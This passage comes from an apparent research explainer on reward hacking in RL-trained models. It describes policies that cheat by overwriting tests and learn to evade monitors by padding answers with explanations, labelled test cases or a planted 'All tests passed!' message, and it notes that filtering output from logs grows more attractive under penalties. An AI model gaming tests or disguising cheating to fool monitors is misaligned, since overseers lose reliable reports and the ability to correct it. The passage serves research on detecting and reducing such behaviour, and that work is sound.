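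For agent reports, auditing low-pass groups would mean reading the full logs for tasks on which the checker rejected most reports. That could leave false claims unpunished on tasks where most reports pass. When Li and colleagues used the weaker correction, the share of cheating found in groups where at least 12 of 16 answers passed rose from about half to over 80%. Their method also assumes a reliable strong check. Even reading the whole log can't reveal output the agent filtered out, so heavier penalties for everything else would make filtering relatively more attractive.

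### Penalising what a monitor flags

A developer can also add a monitor, a model that checks for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds any. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model that could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. The monitor was either a probe or a language-model judge. Both had been highly accurate before training, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

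The policy learned to make its cheating look innocent. When the judge was the monitor, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%, and the share that printed "All tests passed!" rose from 0% to 2%. The judge was slightly less accurate on answers that contained this message. Printing it is the closest behavior observed in training to an agent planting a success message in its log, although the monitor read the answer directly, without a retriever. The tricks also worked on three other judges that the policy had never trained against.

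To test how much the pattern of errors mattered, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the policy could not learn to exploit random errors. With the 90% monitor, cheating received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

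Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but put more pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. In the most heavily penalised setup, 40% of runs degenerated into almost entirely wrong answers. Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, stopped policies from shifting their internal activations to evade the probe. The policies could still cheat in ways the probe had never detected, and when the judge flagged the answers, removing them brought no benefit. With a claim checker, removing flagged reports from training would end the penalty for detected lies but still reward undetected ones.

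Easier tasks also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, all the runs learned to cheat on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% on the easiest, presumably because honest work earned a reward more often on easier problems. A developer could start an agent on tasks it can usually finish, so that it has fewer failures to conceal, but would still have to test the agent's reports on the harder tasks that follow.
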